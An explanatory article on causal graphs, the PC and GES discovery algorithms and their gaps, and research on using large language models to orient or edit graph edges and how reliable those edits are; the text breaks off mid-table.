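# Using Large Language Models to Refine Causal Graphs, and How Reliable the Results Are

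## What is a causal graph, and why do discovery algorithms leave it incomplete?

A causal graph is a diagram of cause and effect in which each node is a variable and an arrow from A to B means that A directly causes B. Epidemiologists, economists and biologists use these graphs to predict the effects of an intervention, such as prescribing a drug, imposing a tax or switching off a gene. Experiments are the surest way to find the arrows, but many would cost too much, take too long or be unethical. So since about 1990, statisticians and computer scientists have written causal discovery algorithms, which infer a causal graph from data that are usually non-experimental. These algorithms leave some arrows undecided and get others wrong. Since about 2023, researchers have tried to refine the results with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which have learned from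 text that smoking causes cancer and not the reverse. They use the models to change the finished graph or to steer the algorithm's search. How much refinement can achieve depends on what the algorithms are missing and why.

An arrow stands for a prediction about experiments. If the graph contains X → Y and someone holds every other variable fixed, X and Y will vary together when that person forces X to vary, but not when the person forces Y to vary (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019, *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*). Most discovery algorithms assume that no path of arrows leads back to its start, which rules out feedback loops. A graph without such loops is called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. The variables with arrows into Y are Y's direct causes, or parents.

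Suppose a study records five things about a group of people: whether they smoke, whether they have bronchitis, the pollen count where they live, whether they cough, and whether they take cough medicine. Suppose too (real medicine is messier) that the true graph has just four arrows:

smoking → bronchitis → cough ← pollen, and cough → medicine

Smoking is then a direct cause of bronchitis but only an indirect cause of coughing, because it acts through bronchitis. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the graph includes. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bridging Causal Discovery and Large Language Models* that an arrow that skips the middle variable of a chain is an error if that variable is in the graph, but correct if it isn't. If the study had never recorded bronchitis, smoking → cough would be correct.

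### Chains, forks and colliders

Without experimental data, a discovery algorithm has to rely on patterns of dependence. It can check which variables carry information about which others, and whether that information disappears once a third variable is fixed.

In a chain, A → B → C, A and C are statistically dependent but become independent given B. In the graph above, smokers cough more than non-smokers, but among people with bronchitis, the two groups cough equally often. A fork, A ← B → C, produces the same pattern, with B as the common cause of A and C. Age makes schoolchildren both taller and better at reading, so height and reading skill are correlated across a school but not among children of the same age.

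In a collider, A → B ← C, fixing the middle variable instead creates a dependence between A and C where there was none. In the example, bronchitis and pollen are independent. But among people who cough, those without bronchitis are more likely to live with high pollen, because something else must be causing their cough.

Why the chain and the fork are indistinguishable takes only a little algebra, which Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, set out. A causal graph splits the joint probability of its variables into one factor per variable, each conditional on that variable's parents. For the chain A → B → C this gives

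P(a) · P(b|a) · P(c|b)

By the definition of conditional probability, P(a)·P(b|a) equals P(b)·P(a|b). Substituting this into the factorisation of the chain A → B → C gives P(b)·P(a|b)·P(c|b), which is the factorisation of the fork. The same step applied to B and C gives P(c)·P(b|c)·P(a|b), the factorisation of the reversed chain A ← B ← C. All three graphs can produce the same set of probability distributions, so no amount of observational data can distinguish them. The collider factorises as P(a)·P(c)·P(b|a,c), which forces A and C to be independent. In the other graphs, A and C are independent only if the probabilities happen to take particular values.

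Verma and Pearl's theorem extends this to graphs of any size. Two DAGs imply the same independences exactly when they have the same links and the same colliders, counting only colliders whose outer variables are not linked. The links without their arrowheads make up the skeleton. All the DAGs that share a skeleton and these colliders form a Markov equivalence class, and a single diagram, the CPDAG (completed partially directed acyclic graph), represents the whole class. In the CPDAG, a link has an arrowhead if it points the same way in every DAG in the class, and is undirected otherwise (Ejaz and Bareinboim, 2025, *Less Greedy Equivalence Search*).

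In the smoking example, only the edge between smoking and bronchitis stays undirected, because reversing smoking → bronchitis neither creates nor destroys a collider. Reversing cough → medicine would make medicine and bronchitis collide at cough, so that arrow is fixed. Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman (2025), in *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes*, use a quick test for any single edge from earlier work by Chickering. An edge v → w can be reversed without leaving the class if and only if v and w have the same parents, not counting v itself. Smoking has no parents and bronchitis has none besides smoking, so the edge between them can be reversed.

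### How PC and GES build a graph

The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, finds the CPDAG by elimination. It assumes that no hidden variable causes two of the recorded ones, and that every independence in the data reflects the graph rather than a numerical coincidence (called faithfulness). Glymour and colleagues demonstrate it on a four-variable graph with the same shape as bronchitis, pollen, cough and medicine. With smoking added, the steps are as follows.

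1. PC starts by linking every pair. Five variables make ten links.
2. It tests each pair for independence and deletes the link wherever the test finds it. Pollen is independent of smoking and of bronchitis, so two links go.
3. It tests the remaining pairs again while holding one neighbouring variable fixed, then two, and so on. Given bronchitis, smoking is independent of both cough and medicine. Given cough, medicine is independent of both bronchitis and pollen. Four more links go, and the four that remain are the skeleton.
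4. It looks for colliders. Bronchitis and pollen have no link but share a neighbour, cough, and they were independent without PC holding cough fixed. In a chain or a fork that could not happen, so PC draws bronchitis → cough ← pollen.
5. It propagates directions. If the edge between cough and medicine pointed at cough, there would be another collider, which step 4 would have found. PC therefore draws cough → medicine.

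No rule orients the edge between smoking and bronchitis, so PC returns it without an arrowhead. *Do we become wiser with time* (2023) restates the propagation rules that Meek published in 1995. Three of them are enough to complete a CPDAG, and a fourth is used when someone adds a direction from outside knowledge. One added direction can therefore orient several other edges, and if it is wrong, it can orient them incorrectly.

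Greedy equivalence search, or GES, builds instead of eliminating. It starts with no edges, adds whichever edge most improves a score, and repeats until no addition helps. Then it deletes edges one at a time for as long as deletion improves the score. The usual score is the Bayesian information criterion, which Nazaret and Blei (2025), in *Extremely Greedy Equivalence Search*, write in a form equivalent to

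BIC = log L − (k/2) · log n

Here L is the highest likelihood that the graph can give the data, k is the number of parameters and n is the number of samples. Some papers, such as *Scaling up Greedy Causal Search for Continuous Variables* (2015), double the whole score, which leaves the ranking of graphs unchanged. The second term penalizes complexity. With 1,000 samples, each extra parameter must raise the log-likelihood by about 3.45 to improve the score. In a linear model with normally distributed noise, an extra arrow does this only if the corresponding partial correlation exceeds roughly 0.08.

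In such models, BIC gives the same score to every DAG in an equivalence class, so GES cannot orient the smoking edge either. With unlimited data and under nearly the same assumptions, PC and GES reach the same class. On real samples their results often differ, and the edges that differ are natural ones to ask a language model about.

By assuming more about how causes produce effects, some methods can orient edges that the equivalence class leaves undirected. If Y is a linear function of X plus independent noise, and at most one of X and the noise is normally distributed, then regressing X on Y leaves residuals that depend on Y, which identifies X as the cause. LiNGAM uses this asymmetry, and additive-noise models do something similar for nonlinear relations. The extra arrows may be wrong if the assumptions don't hold.

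### Two kinds of gap

An undirected edge in a correct CPDAG means that observational data cannot determine the edge's direction without stronger assumptions, even with a million more patients.

How common such edges are depends on the graph. *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models* (Gillispie, 2013) reports a count for graphs of up to ten variables, with about 0.267 classes for every DAG, or fewer than four DAGs per class on average. Classes with a single member were the most common. This average is probably a poor guide to real causal systems, because it gives every possible DAG equal weight and almost all possible DAGs are dense with arrows, while real systems are probably sparse. Jahn and colleagues proved that when each variable has only a few links on average, the expected size of the class grows almost exponentially with the number of variables. Part of the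 proof is that reversible edges with no endpoints in common can each be reversed independently of the rest, so a graph with ten such edges belongs to a class of at least 2¹⁰, or 1,024, graphs.

Besides leaving a graph incomplete, discovery algorithms can make errors because of small samples, hidden common causes or false assumptions. *How PC-based Methods Err* (Faltenbacher, Wahl and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of each.

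In a small sample, the PC algorithm can draw an arrow backwards. If both effects in a chain X → Y → Z have weak coefficients of 0.2, the effect of X on Z is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which a test on 500 people would usually miss. When the test misses it, PC deletes the link between X and Z in its first round of tests, with no other variable held fixed, and so concludes that Y must be a collider. It draws X → Y ← Z, which reverses the arrow between Y and Z. The mistake can't be detected from PC's output, because the output is consistent with every test PC ran.

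A hidden common cause can make PC's graph misleading even when the tests are perfect. If an unrecorded variable drives both X and Y, PC links them, and a reader will assume that one causes the other when neither does. A related algorithm, FCI, allows for hidden causes and can sometimes establish that one exists, but it leaves more of the graph undecided.

The third case violates faithfulness. Each unit increase in X raises Y by 2 directly and lowers it by 2 through a chain of intermediate variables. The effects cancel, so X and Y look independent, and PC deletes an arrow that belongs in the graph.

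GES's own weakness is that its search gets stuck. Nazaret and Blei ran it on simulated data with 10,000 samples and found that it returned too many edges, especially when the true graph was dense. The true graph consistently had the better score, so the problem was the search, not BIC. Ejaz and Bareinboim found the same problem within a single step of the search. In 100 simulated datasets of 1,000 samples each, they compared candidate edges that GES might add next. In 31 percent of the datasets, the highest-scoring edge was not in the true graph.

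A larger sample does not always help either, at the sizes researchers usually have. Zhu, Tay and Zhang (2026), in *Causal discovery methods in psychological research*, cite simulations in which the precision of a fast version of GES peaked at around 400 samples and then fell, apparently because BIC's penalty becomes too weak as the sample grows. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery in Observational Medical Research*, reviewed 72 medical studies that used discovery algorithms and found that common problems included unmeasured confounders, unvalidated assumptions and, in more than a fifth of the studies, small samples.

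The two kinds of gap need different treatment. Outside knowledge that orients an undirected edge in a correct CPDAG doesn't conflict with the data, because the data are consistent with either direction. But outside knowledge that deletes a link or reverses an arrow PC has drawn contradicts a statistical result, and somebody has to decide which of the two to trust.

### Counting the mistakes

Researchers score a graph by comparing it with a reference graph, a published or simulated graph that they treat as correct. Suppose an algorithm run on the five variables proposes bronchitis → smoking, bronchitis → cough, pollen → cough and pollen → medicine. It has reversed one arrow, missed one and added a false one.

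| Pair | Reference graph | Proposed graph | Precision and recall | SHD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| smoking, bronchitis | smoking → bronchitis | bronchitis → smoking | 1 false positive, 1 false negative | 1 |
| bronchitis, cough | bronchitis → cough | bronchitis → cough | 1 true positive | 0 |
| pollen, cough | pollen → cough | pollen → cough | 1 true positive | 0 |
| cough, medicine | cough → medicine | no edge | 1 false negative | 1 |
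| pollen, medicine | no edge | pollen → medicine | 1 false positive | 1 |

Precision is the share of proposed arrows that are right, here 2 of 4, or 0.5. Recall is the share of true arrows that the algorithm found, again 2 of 4. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), also 0.5 here. The structural Hamming distance, or SHD, is the number of arrow additions, deletions and reversals needed to turn the proposed graph into the reference graph. Lower is better, and here it is 3.

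The reversed arrow counts as two errors in F1 but only one in SHD. Under the definition in *MaSCoD* (2026), an arrow is a true positive only if its direction matches, so a reversal lowers both precision and recall. SHD counts a reversal as a single operation, as *Structural Agnostic Modeling* (2018) and *Mapping and Advancing the Scalability-Accuracy Frontier of Nonlinear Causal Discovery* (2026) both state. If a language model corrected the direction of the smoking arrow and changed nothing else, F1 would rise from 0.5 to 0.75, while SHD would fall only from 3 to 2.

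Two papers can correctly report different scores for the same graph because they use different scoring conventions. If only the skeleton is scored, the proposed graph already has 3 of its 4 links right, for an F1 of 0.75, and reversing the smoking arrow would not raise the score. *MaSCoD* also reports a normalised Hamming distance, which compares the two graphs cell by cell in a table of all ordered pairs. A reversed arrow changes two cells, so the example scores 4 out of 25, or 0.16. *Structural Agnostic Modeling* counts each undirected edge as half an arrow in either direction. All of these measures weight every arrow equally, whatever its influence on an estimated effect. A separate measure, the structural intervention distance, is meant to capture that influence.

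### Experts, and a cheaper substitute

Any doctor could have used medical knowledge to orient the smoking edge. Researchers have long filled gaps with this kind of knowledge, and much of the standard software lets them forbid or require an edge before the algorithm runs. They also draw many causal graphs without an algorithm, using earlier studies and expert judgment. But *Toward a causal model of chronic back pain* notes that such knowledge is rarely enough to describe a causal system completely, and that a graph of every plausible influence on back pain would be too tangled to be much use in practice.

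Expert time is the other constraint. Five variables make 10 pairs and fifty make 1,225, each with at least three possible answers (an arrow one way, an arrow the other way, or none). Hiremath, Janzing and colleagues (2025), in *From Guess2Graph*, call reliance on human input unsustainable as graphs grow, in both mental effort and money. A language model can suggest an answer for every pair among fifty variables in minutes. It works from the variables' names and needs no data, so small samples do not affect its answers.

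Hiremath and colleagues acknowledge several known faults in language models, including graphs that are not valid DAGs, answers that change with the wording of the question, and poor estimates of their own uncertainty. They add that human experts are also biased and inconsistent.

In *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents*, Zheng, Verma and colleagues (2026), including Peter Spirtes, after whom PC is partly named, object on principle to letting a language model supply edges, directions or constraints. They argue that nobody could then tell whether an arrow reflects the dataset, common belief in the training text, the phrasing of the prompt or an invention. They would still let a model explain methods, inspect data and suggest assumptions, and let users and domain experts add knowledge if they do so openly. The objection is strongest for the edges where help is most welcome, those the data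 cannot orient. PC and GES would accept an arrow between smoking and bronchitis in either direction, and no test they run could show it to be wrong, so its value depends entirely on how the model arrived at it.

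## Where does a language model's causal knowledge come from?

When researchers ask a language model about an edge, they usually give it none of the data. They give it the names of two variables, sometimes with a short description of each, and the model answers from what it learned in training. The prompt in *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2024) is typical. It describes the task as judging cause and effect from common sense, names two events, and includes a question such as "Does 'it is raining' cause 'carrying an umbrella'?", with instructions to explain step by step and finish with yes or no. The sample answer to this question explains that people use umbrellas to keep dry in the rain, and ends with yes.

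A second prompt reverses the question. A single yes gives an arrow in that direction, and two noes give no edge. Two yeses mean that each variable causes the other, which a DAG cannot contain. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, Feng and colleagues asked each question ten times and took the majority answer.

For the edge between smoking and bronchitis, the prompt would contain those two words and nothing about the people in the study, so the model has to rely on what the words mean. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 about a textbook graph in which two variables record whether John and Mary make a phone call. GPT-4 replied that it had no information about John or Mary, and either reported no connection or declined to judge.

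### Causal parrots

Language models have scored well on some causal tests using only the names of the variables. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), Emre Kıcıman, Robert Ness, Amit Sharma and Chenhao Tan reported that GPT-3 and GPT-4 beat the best statistical methods on several public datasets. One of their tests used the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, a collection of 108 pairs such as altitude and temperature. Its creators meant it for algorithms that try to tell cause from effect using measurements, but the language models could do well without them.

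Some of that success may be memorisation of the benchmark. Feng and colleagues note that GPT-4, given part of the Tübingen data table, could reproduce 61 percent of the rest. Zečević and colleagues add that the benchmark's creators do not guarantee that every answer in it is correct. One pair is the week in which a measurement was taken and the protein content of cows' milk that week, and it is hard to say what a correct answer would show.

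As their main objection, Zečević and colleagues conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, its training text contained the fact, and repeating it was the best way to reduce the model's training error. They call such models "causal parrots". A person can learn that temperature falls with altitude by carrying a thermometer up a mountain or by reading about it in Wikipedia, but a language model can learn it only from text.

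The conjecture would explain how a system that learns only from correlations can give causal answers. Sentences are an unusual kind of observational data, because some of them report the results of experiments. By learning which words tend to appear with "altitude" and "temperature", a model picks up the fact that altitude affects temperature without running an experiment, and it picks up false claims the same way.

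Zečević and colleagues did not prove this, because a proof would require finding the relevant facts in the training text, which they considered close to infeasible. Instead, they asked several models about every pair of variables in six small graphs. GPT-4's average F1 was between 0.51 and 0.64 on the five graphs for which they could score it. These scores are mediocre for topics like health and driving, but they don't settle the question, because either poor recall or poor reasoning would produce them.

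### What the training text contains

In *On the Reliability of Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2025), Feng and colleagues got closer to an answer by choosing models whose training text anyone can search. They used OLMo-7b-Instruct, trained on the Dolma text collection, and BLOOM-7b1, trained on ROOTS. For each causal relation, they counted how often the text stated it, in phrasings such as "X causes Y", "X leads to Y" and "Y is a result of X". They then compared the counts with the models' accuracy on about 2,700 relations from two databases of causal claims, ConceptNet and CauseNet, and on six published causal graphs, on subjects including diabetes, Arctic sea ice and car insurance.

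The models did better on relations that the text stated more often. Feng and colleagues grouped the relations by frequency, and on the six graphs the rank correlation between a group's frequency and its F1 was 0.9 for both models. The linear correlations were much less consistent. For BLOOM's accuracy on CauseNet, the linear correlation was about 0.01, although the rank correlation was still 0.69. Group averages also leave out the variation among individual relations, so these figures are a poor guide to how a model will do on a particular edge.

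A correlation between frequency and accuracy doesn't prove that frequency is responsible, because relations that people often write about may be easier to work out. To test whether frequency itself matters, the researchers invented 100 causal relations between things that do not exist, with names such as "blaonge" and "goloneke". They inserted these relations into ordinary documents 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 times, then trained OLMo further on those documents. Accuracy rose with every increase in the number of mentions. OLMo had no other information about these invented things, so the repetition must have made the difference.

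False statements in the text have the opposite effect. Dolma contains "smoking causes lung cancer" 13,652 times and "lung cancer causes smoking" 99 times. Across both collections, correct relations were on average about 12 times as common as incorrect ones. Feng and colleagues measured a model's confidence in a correct relation by how many of its ten answers were yes. This confidence tended to be lower where false versions were relatively more common. They confirmed the effect with invented words, using 1,000 copies of each correct relation and adding up to 1,000 reversed or negated versions. As they added more, OLMo's confidence in the correct relation fell. This process separates a well-tested finding from a popular mistake only because people usually repeat the finding more often.

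The third factor the researchers studied was context. Rain may cause flooding during a monsoon in a city with poor drains, but not during a drizzle in a city with good ones. They took 100 relations from each database and had GPT-4o write five scenarios that strengthened each relation and five that weakened it. In one of the test sets, GPT-4o answered yes to 87 percent of the relations without a scenario, 96 percent with a strengthening one and 35 percent with a weakening one. Human annotators largely agreed with GPT-4o about the scenarios, so it was usually right to change its answer. Every dataset has a context, but a prompt that contains only variable names leaves it out, so an answer that is right for the general population may be wrong for the patients of a single intensive care unit.

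These results suggest a limit on how much language models can help with causal discovery. Models are most accurate on relations that many people have already written about, and Feng and colleagues conclude that models have limited ability to generalise to new or rare relations. They also cite earlier work in which GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse on events after January 2022 than on older ones. A model can easily orient smoking → bronchitis, but doctors already know that direction. Researchers often use discovery algorithms to study relations that nobody has established, such as the effect of a newly measured protein on a disease, and a model has the least to recall about these.

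OLMo and BLOOM are small models by the standards of late 2026, with about 7 billion parameters each. A larger model probably retains more of the rare facts in its training data. It might also derive an unfamiliar relation from training text about similar ones, but that would take inference as well as recall.

### Inferring a cause from correlations

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test, Corr2Cause, in which recall doesn't help because the variables are just letters. Each question gives a list of which variables are correlated and which are independent, followed by a causal claim, and the model has to judge whether the claim follows.

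If A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other, "A directly causes C" is valid, because a collider at C is the only graph that fits. If all three variables correlate but A is independent of C given B, "A directly causes B" is invalid, because a fork and a reversed chain also fit. To produce many such questions, Jin and colleagues generated every distinct DAG with two to six variables and grouped the DAGs into Markov equivalence classes. A claim is valid only if it is true of every DAG in its class. The full dataset has more than 200,000 questions.

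None of the 17 models tested on Corr2Cause in 2023 did well. GPT-4 had an F1 of 0.29, against 0.20 for random guessing. Training on Corr2Cause questions raised the scores, but the models had mostly learned the wording. The best trained model, a version of the older and smaller RoBERTa, reached 0.95. Its score fell to 0.55 when the researchers paraphrased the claims, and to 0.68 when they changed only the letters that named the variables.

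Later models are much better at this. In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) tested OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, reasoning models that work through many intermediate steps before answering. One version used a single prompt that summarised the PC algorithm. The other used four prompts, one each for finding the skeleton, finding the colliders, propagating the directions and judging the claim.

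| Model | Prompting | F1 on Corr2Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | none | 0.20 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | single prompt | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | single prompt with PC's steps | 0.65 |
| o3-mini | single prompt with PC's steps | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | four prompts | 0.80 |
| o3-mini | four prompts | 0.84 |

Part of the improvement over GPT-4 may come from the prompt, since GPT-4 did not get PC's steps. *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation* (Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that leading a model through PC one step at a time improved results for all five models tested. The method still worked when the variables were renamed or the questions reworded. In the four-prompt test, o3-mini made almost no mistakes on the skeleton (F1 of 1.00) or the colliders (0.99). Most of its errors came in the last step, when it had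 to decide whether a claim was true of every graph in the class.

Small models still score poorly on Corr2Cause. *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which scored between 22 and 35 out of 100. Training on 66,603 other causal problems raised the score of one, Qwen3-4B, from 32 to 48. The o3-mini results, meanwhile, are already old. In one set of results from *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark of causal reasoning by data-science agents, GPT-6 came first with a pass rate of 96 percent. That is a different task from Corr2Cause, but it suggests that the best current models could score well above the 2025 results.

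PC already carries out the kind of inference that Corr2Cause tests, so even a perfect score on it would not fill the gaps that the algorithm leaves. To orient the edge between smoking and bronchitis, a language model has to use information in its training text or something it can infer from that text.

### Does next-word prediction rule out causal knowledge?

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support*, argue that the way language models work makes them unfit for identifying causes. A language model predicts each word from all the words before it. For a text of T words, this amounts to splitting the probability of the whole text as follows:

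P(x₁) · P(x₂|x₁) · … · P(x_T|x₁, …, x_{T−1})

A causal graph splits a joint probability differently, with each variable conditional only on its parents. Their example is rain (X), which makes the ground wet (Z), which makes people walk carefully (Y). The causal factorisation is

P(x) · P(z|x) · P(y|z)

whereas the factorisation in word order is

P(x) · P(z|x) · P(y|x,z)

The last factor includes rain, although knowing about rain doesn't help us predict how people walk once we know that the ground is wet. Wu and colleagues conclude that prediction in word order cannot capture such independences, and that language models therefore have no theoretical basis for identifying causes.

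The conclusion doesn't follow, because the word-order formula is the chain rule of probability, which holds for every distribution, including those that a causal graph generates. Suppose people walk carefully on wet ground 80 percent of the time, whether rain or a sprinkler made it wet. Then P(y|x,z) and P(y|z) are both 0.8, and the two factorisations are equal. A model that has learned the right probabilities will predict 0.8 whether or not the sentence mentions rain. So the factorisation alone does not limit which distributions or independences a model can represent.

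The argument also wrongly equates words with the variables. The x's in a language model's formula are words in a text, and their order need not match the order of events. For example, "The ground is wet because it rained" mentions the effect before the cause but still describes the causal relation correctly.

Even a perfectly learned distribution can leave the direction of some causal arrows undecided. This limit applies equally to the PC and GES algorithms, but a language model can get around it because its training text contains explicit causal claims. The Corr2Cause results are also evidence against the claim that a model that produces its answers one word at a time cannot infer causal structure. DeepSeek-R1 works this way, and it recovered nearly every skeleton and collider from lists of independences.

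Wu and colleagues' second argument is empirical. They report that models' causal judgments depend on the order of words in a text, the amount of irrelevant detail and the distance between mentions of the two events. They propose that language models help an algorithm search for good graphs but never decide whether an edge exists or which way it points. This unreliability is a better reason for that rule than the factorisation is.

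### Recalled facts, with and without the papers

A model that only recalls facts can still be useful, since a single correct fact is enough to orient an edge. Feng and colleagues make this point, although their experiments support the parrot view. They cite several studies in which combining a language model with a statistical method helped, even if the model's contribution was mostly memory. For the graph to be right, the fact must be correct, apply to the people in the dataset and describe a direct cause. Users have little way to check any of this, because a model's memory doesn't come with references. Zheng and colleagues object to edges from language models for much the same reason.

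Retrieval-augmented generation, which gives the model relevant papers along with the question, could help with both problems. The papers may cover relations too rare for the model to have learned well, and a user can read them. Batool, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Causal Discovery in Cerebral Palsy*, tested this on two expert-drawn graphs. One shows what determines how much energy children with cerebral palsy use in walking, and the other shows what determines how their gait changes after orthopaedic treatment. The researchers collected more than 2,500 papers, leaving out the two that contained the reference graphs, and compared four retrieval methods. They used DeepSeek-v4-flash throughout.

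| Method | F1, energy graph | F1, gait graph |
|---|---|---|
| PC, from the data alone | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash, names only | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash, with descriptions of the variables | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Best retrieval method for each graph | 0.83 | 0.63 |

On the energy graph all four retrieval methods helped, and the best of them cut the structural Hamming distance from 28 to 12. On the gait graph none of them matched the F1 of the model without papers, but the difference in recall is only two arrows. The scores imply that this graph has only 16 arrows, and that the model found 15 without papers and 13 with the best retrieval method. Simply describing the variables helped on both graphs. PC's low scores may understate how well the data-driven approach works, because the reference graphs came from experts, who draw on much the same literature as the model.

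Papers can mislead a model because many report associations, indirect effects or results from patients in different circumstances, none of which justifies a direct arrow. Retrieving more passages did not reliably help. When Batool and colleagues varied the number of retrieved passages from 5 to 30, the simplest retrieval method did best on the energy graph with 20 and worse with 30, possibly because the extra passages were irrelevant or repetitive.

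## How does a language model add, remove or turn edges in a finished graph?

One way to combine data with a language model's knowledge is to run a discovery algorithm first and then let the model edit its graph. Some methods let the model orient only the edges that the algorithm left undirected. Others let it add, delete or reverse any edge, with or without a check against the data. Giving the model more freedom lets it fix more of the algorithm's errors, but it can also wrongly change more of the correct edges.

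### Orienting only the undirected edges

In *Causal Discovery with Language Models as Imperfect Experts*, Long, Piché and colleagues (2023) keep everything already in the CPDAG and ask the model only about the undirected edges. For each edge, they give the model two statements, such as "lung cancer causes cigarette smoking" and its reverse, and ask which is more likely to be true. They offer no "neither" option because the method takes the link itself as given. The model's probabilities for the two answers show how strongly it favours each direction. Because the same prompt always gives the same probabilities, they vary the verb, choosing at random from 20 that include "causes", "triggers" and "gives rise to".

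One new direction often settles other edges too. The algorithm has already found every collider, so no new direction may create another, and none may complete a loop. Meek's four propagation rules work out the consequences, and *Subset verification and search algorithms for causal DAGs* (2023) writes them out in full. Each rule turns an undirected edge A – B into A → B in one situation:

1. C → A, and C has no link to B. The direction B → A would make a new collider at A.
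2. A → C → B. The direction B → A would complete a loop.
3. C → B ← D, A has links to C and D, and C and D have no link to each other. With B → A, avoiding a loop would require both C → A and D → A, which is a new collider.
4. D → C → B, A has links to C and D, and D has no link to B. With B → A, avoiding loops would require C → A and then D → A, so D and B would form a new collider at A.

*Causal inference and causal explanation with background knowledge* (Meek, 1995) proved that these rules find every direction that follows from the algorithm's output and the added knowledge. If an added direction contradicts one that the rules have already fixed, Meek's procedure stops and reports failure, but it doesn't identify which answer is wrong.

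### How one wrong answer reverses three edges

Suppose the algorithm returns A – B – C – D with no directions, and the true graph is A ← B ← C ← D. The three edges can be directed in eight ways. Four of these put a collider at B or C, which the data rule out. The other four are A → B → C → D, A ← B → C → D, A ← B ← C → D and the true graph.

Now the model wrongly answers that A causes B. The edge between B and C must then become B → C, because C → B would make a collider at B. For the same reason, the edge between C and D must become C → D. This one mistake reverses all three edges and leaves no undirected edge in the finished graph to show the reader that a direction was uncertain. The correct answer, B → A, would have ruled out only one of the four candidates.

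The difference arises because new directions spread only downstream, as *Subset verification and search algorithms for causal DAGs* proves. The arrow A → B has two edges downstream of it, while B → A has none. If the model had wrongly answered C → D for the last edge, it would have done less damage, because the other two edges would have stayed undirected.

### A tolerance for error

To guard against such mistakes, Long and colleagues collect an answer for every undirected edge before they orient any. They assume that the expert, human or machine, gets each edge wrong with the same probability, ε, independently of the others. They start by treating every graph in the equivalence class as equally probable, then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each graph given all the answers.

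The user chooses a tolerance, η, the acceptable risk of excluding the true graph. The method adds directions one at a time, applying Meek's rules after each, as long as the probability that the true graph is still among the candidates is at least 1 − η. One version picks the direction that leaves the fewest candidates, and another picks the direction least likely to exclude the true graph.

In the four-variable example, let ε be 0.1, and suppose the model answers A → B (wrong), C → B (right) and D → C (right). The three answers can't all be true, because the first two make B a collider.

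| Candidate graph | Answers it agrees with | Likelihood of the answers | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B → C → D | 1 of 3 | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 0.09 |
| A ← B → C → D | 0 of 3 | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 | 0.01 |
| A ← B ← C → D | 1 of 3 | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 0.09 |
| A ← B ← C ← D (true) | 2 of 3 | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 0.81 |

With a tolerance of 0.15, the cautious version orients B → A and C → B, which leaves two candidates with a combined probability of 0.90. Adding D → C would leave only the true graph, but that graph has a probability of 0.81, below the required 0.85. The method therefore stops and leaves the edge between C and D undirected. The wrong answer did not cause a wrong orientation, because it conflicted with the other two answers.

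This protection fails when the model's errors are consistent with one another. If the model gets all three edges backwards, the completely reversed graph has a probability of 0.89 and the true graph about 0.001, so the method accepts the wrong graph. The method assumes that errors are independent, in which case three mistakes in a row should happen only once in a thousand times. But a model that misinterprets what one variable measures could easily get every edge around it wrong. *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025) states that the independence assumption is often unrealistic because experts usually make systematic errors.

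Long and colleagues tested the method on four published networks with between 8 and 37 variables. They gave it the true CPDAG, computed from each reference graph, so every link was correct from the start. The true graph stayed among the candidates as often as the tolerance required when simulated experts erred at a fixed rate. Answers from two versions of GPT-3.5 brought the graphs closer to the truth, but on ALARM, a patient-monitoring network, the method excluded the true graph even at low tolerances. Long and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous variable descriptions. One version, text-davinci-003, was also often overconfident, so the method underestimated the risk of error and accepted wrong directions.

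Some answers scored as errors may be reasonable. The reference graph for CHILD, a network about newborn babies, has an arrow from disease to age, where most people would expect the reverse.

A current model would probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5, but starting from a perfect CPDAG was a large advantage. In *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution*, Batool, Qiu and colleagues (2026) reran the method on five datasets, apparently starting from graphs estimated from data and using GPT-4o. The method had a lower F1 than plain PC on four of the five, including a simulated Alzheimer's dataset where it scored 0.01 and PC scored 0.09. A method that only orients edges can't restore a missing link or delete a false one, so it keeps every error in the skeleton.

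### Reviewing every edge

Khatibi, Abbasian and colleagues (2024), in *ALCM*, let GPT-4 change the skeleton as well. Their program turns each arrow in the algorithm's graph into a prompt with five parts:

- instructions that describe the model's role
- the name of the discovery algorithm and its output
- the subject of the dataset and descriptions of its variables
- the question, such as whether A causes B
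- the format of the answer

GPT-4 can keep, reverse or delete each arrow it reviews. It can also add arrows, including ones that involve variables nobody measured. In an example about lung disease, it added genetic factors as a cause of lung cancer, with moderate to high confidence. But the program asks GPT-4 only about the arrows that the algorithm found, so a link the algorithm missed is added only if GPT-4 suggests it while reviewing another arrow. The published procedure doesn't check edits against the data or look for loops.

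Khatibi and colleagues tested this on seven public benchmarks, with PC supplying the initial graph. The table gives F1 scores.

| Dataset | PC | Language model alone | PC's graph after GPT-4's edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
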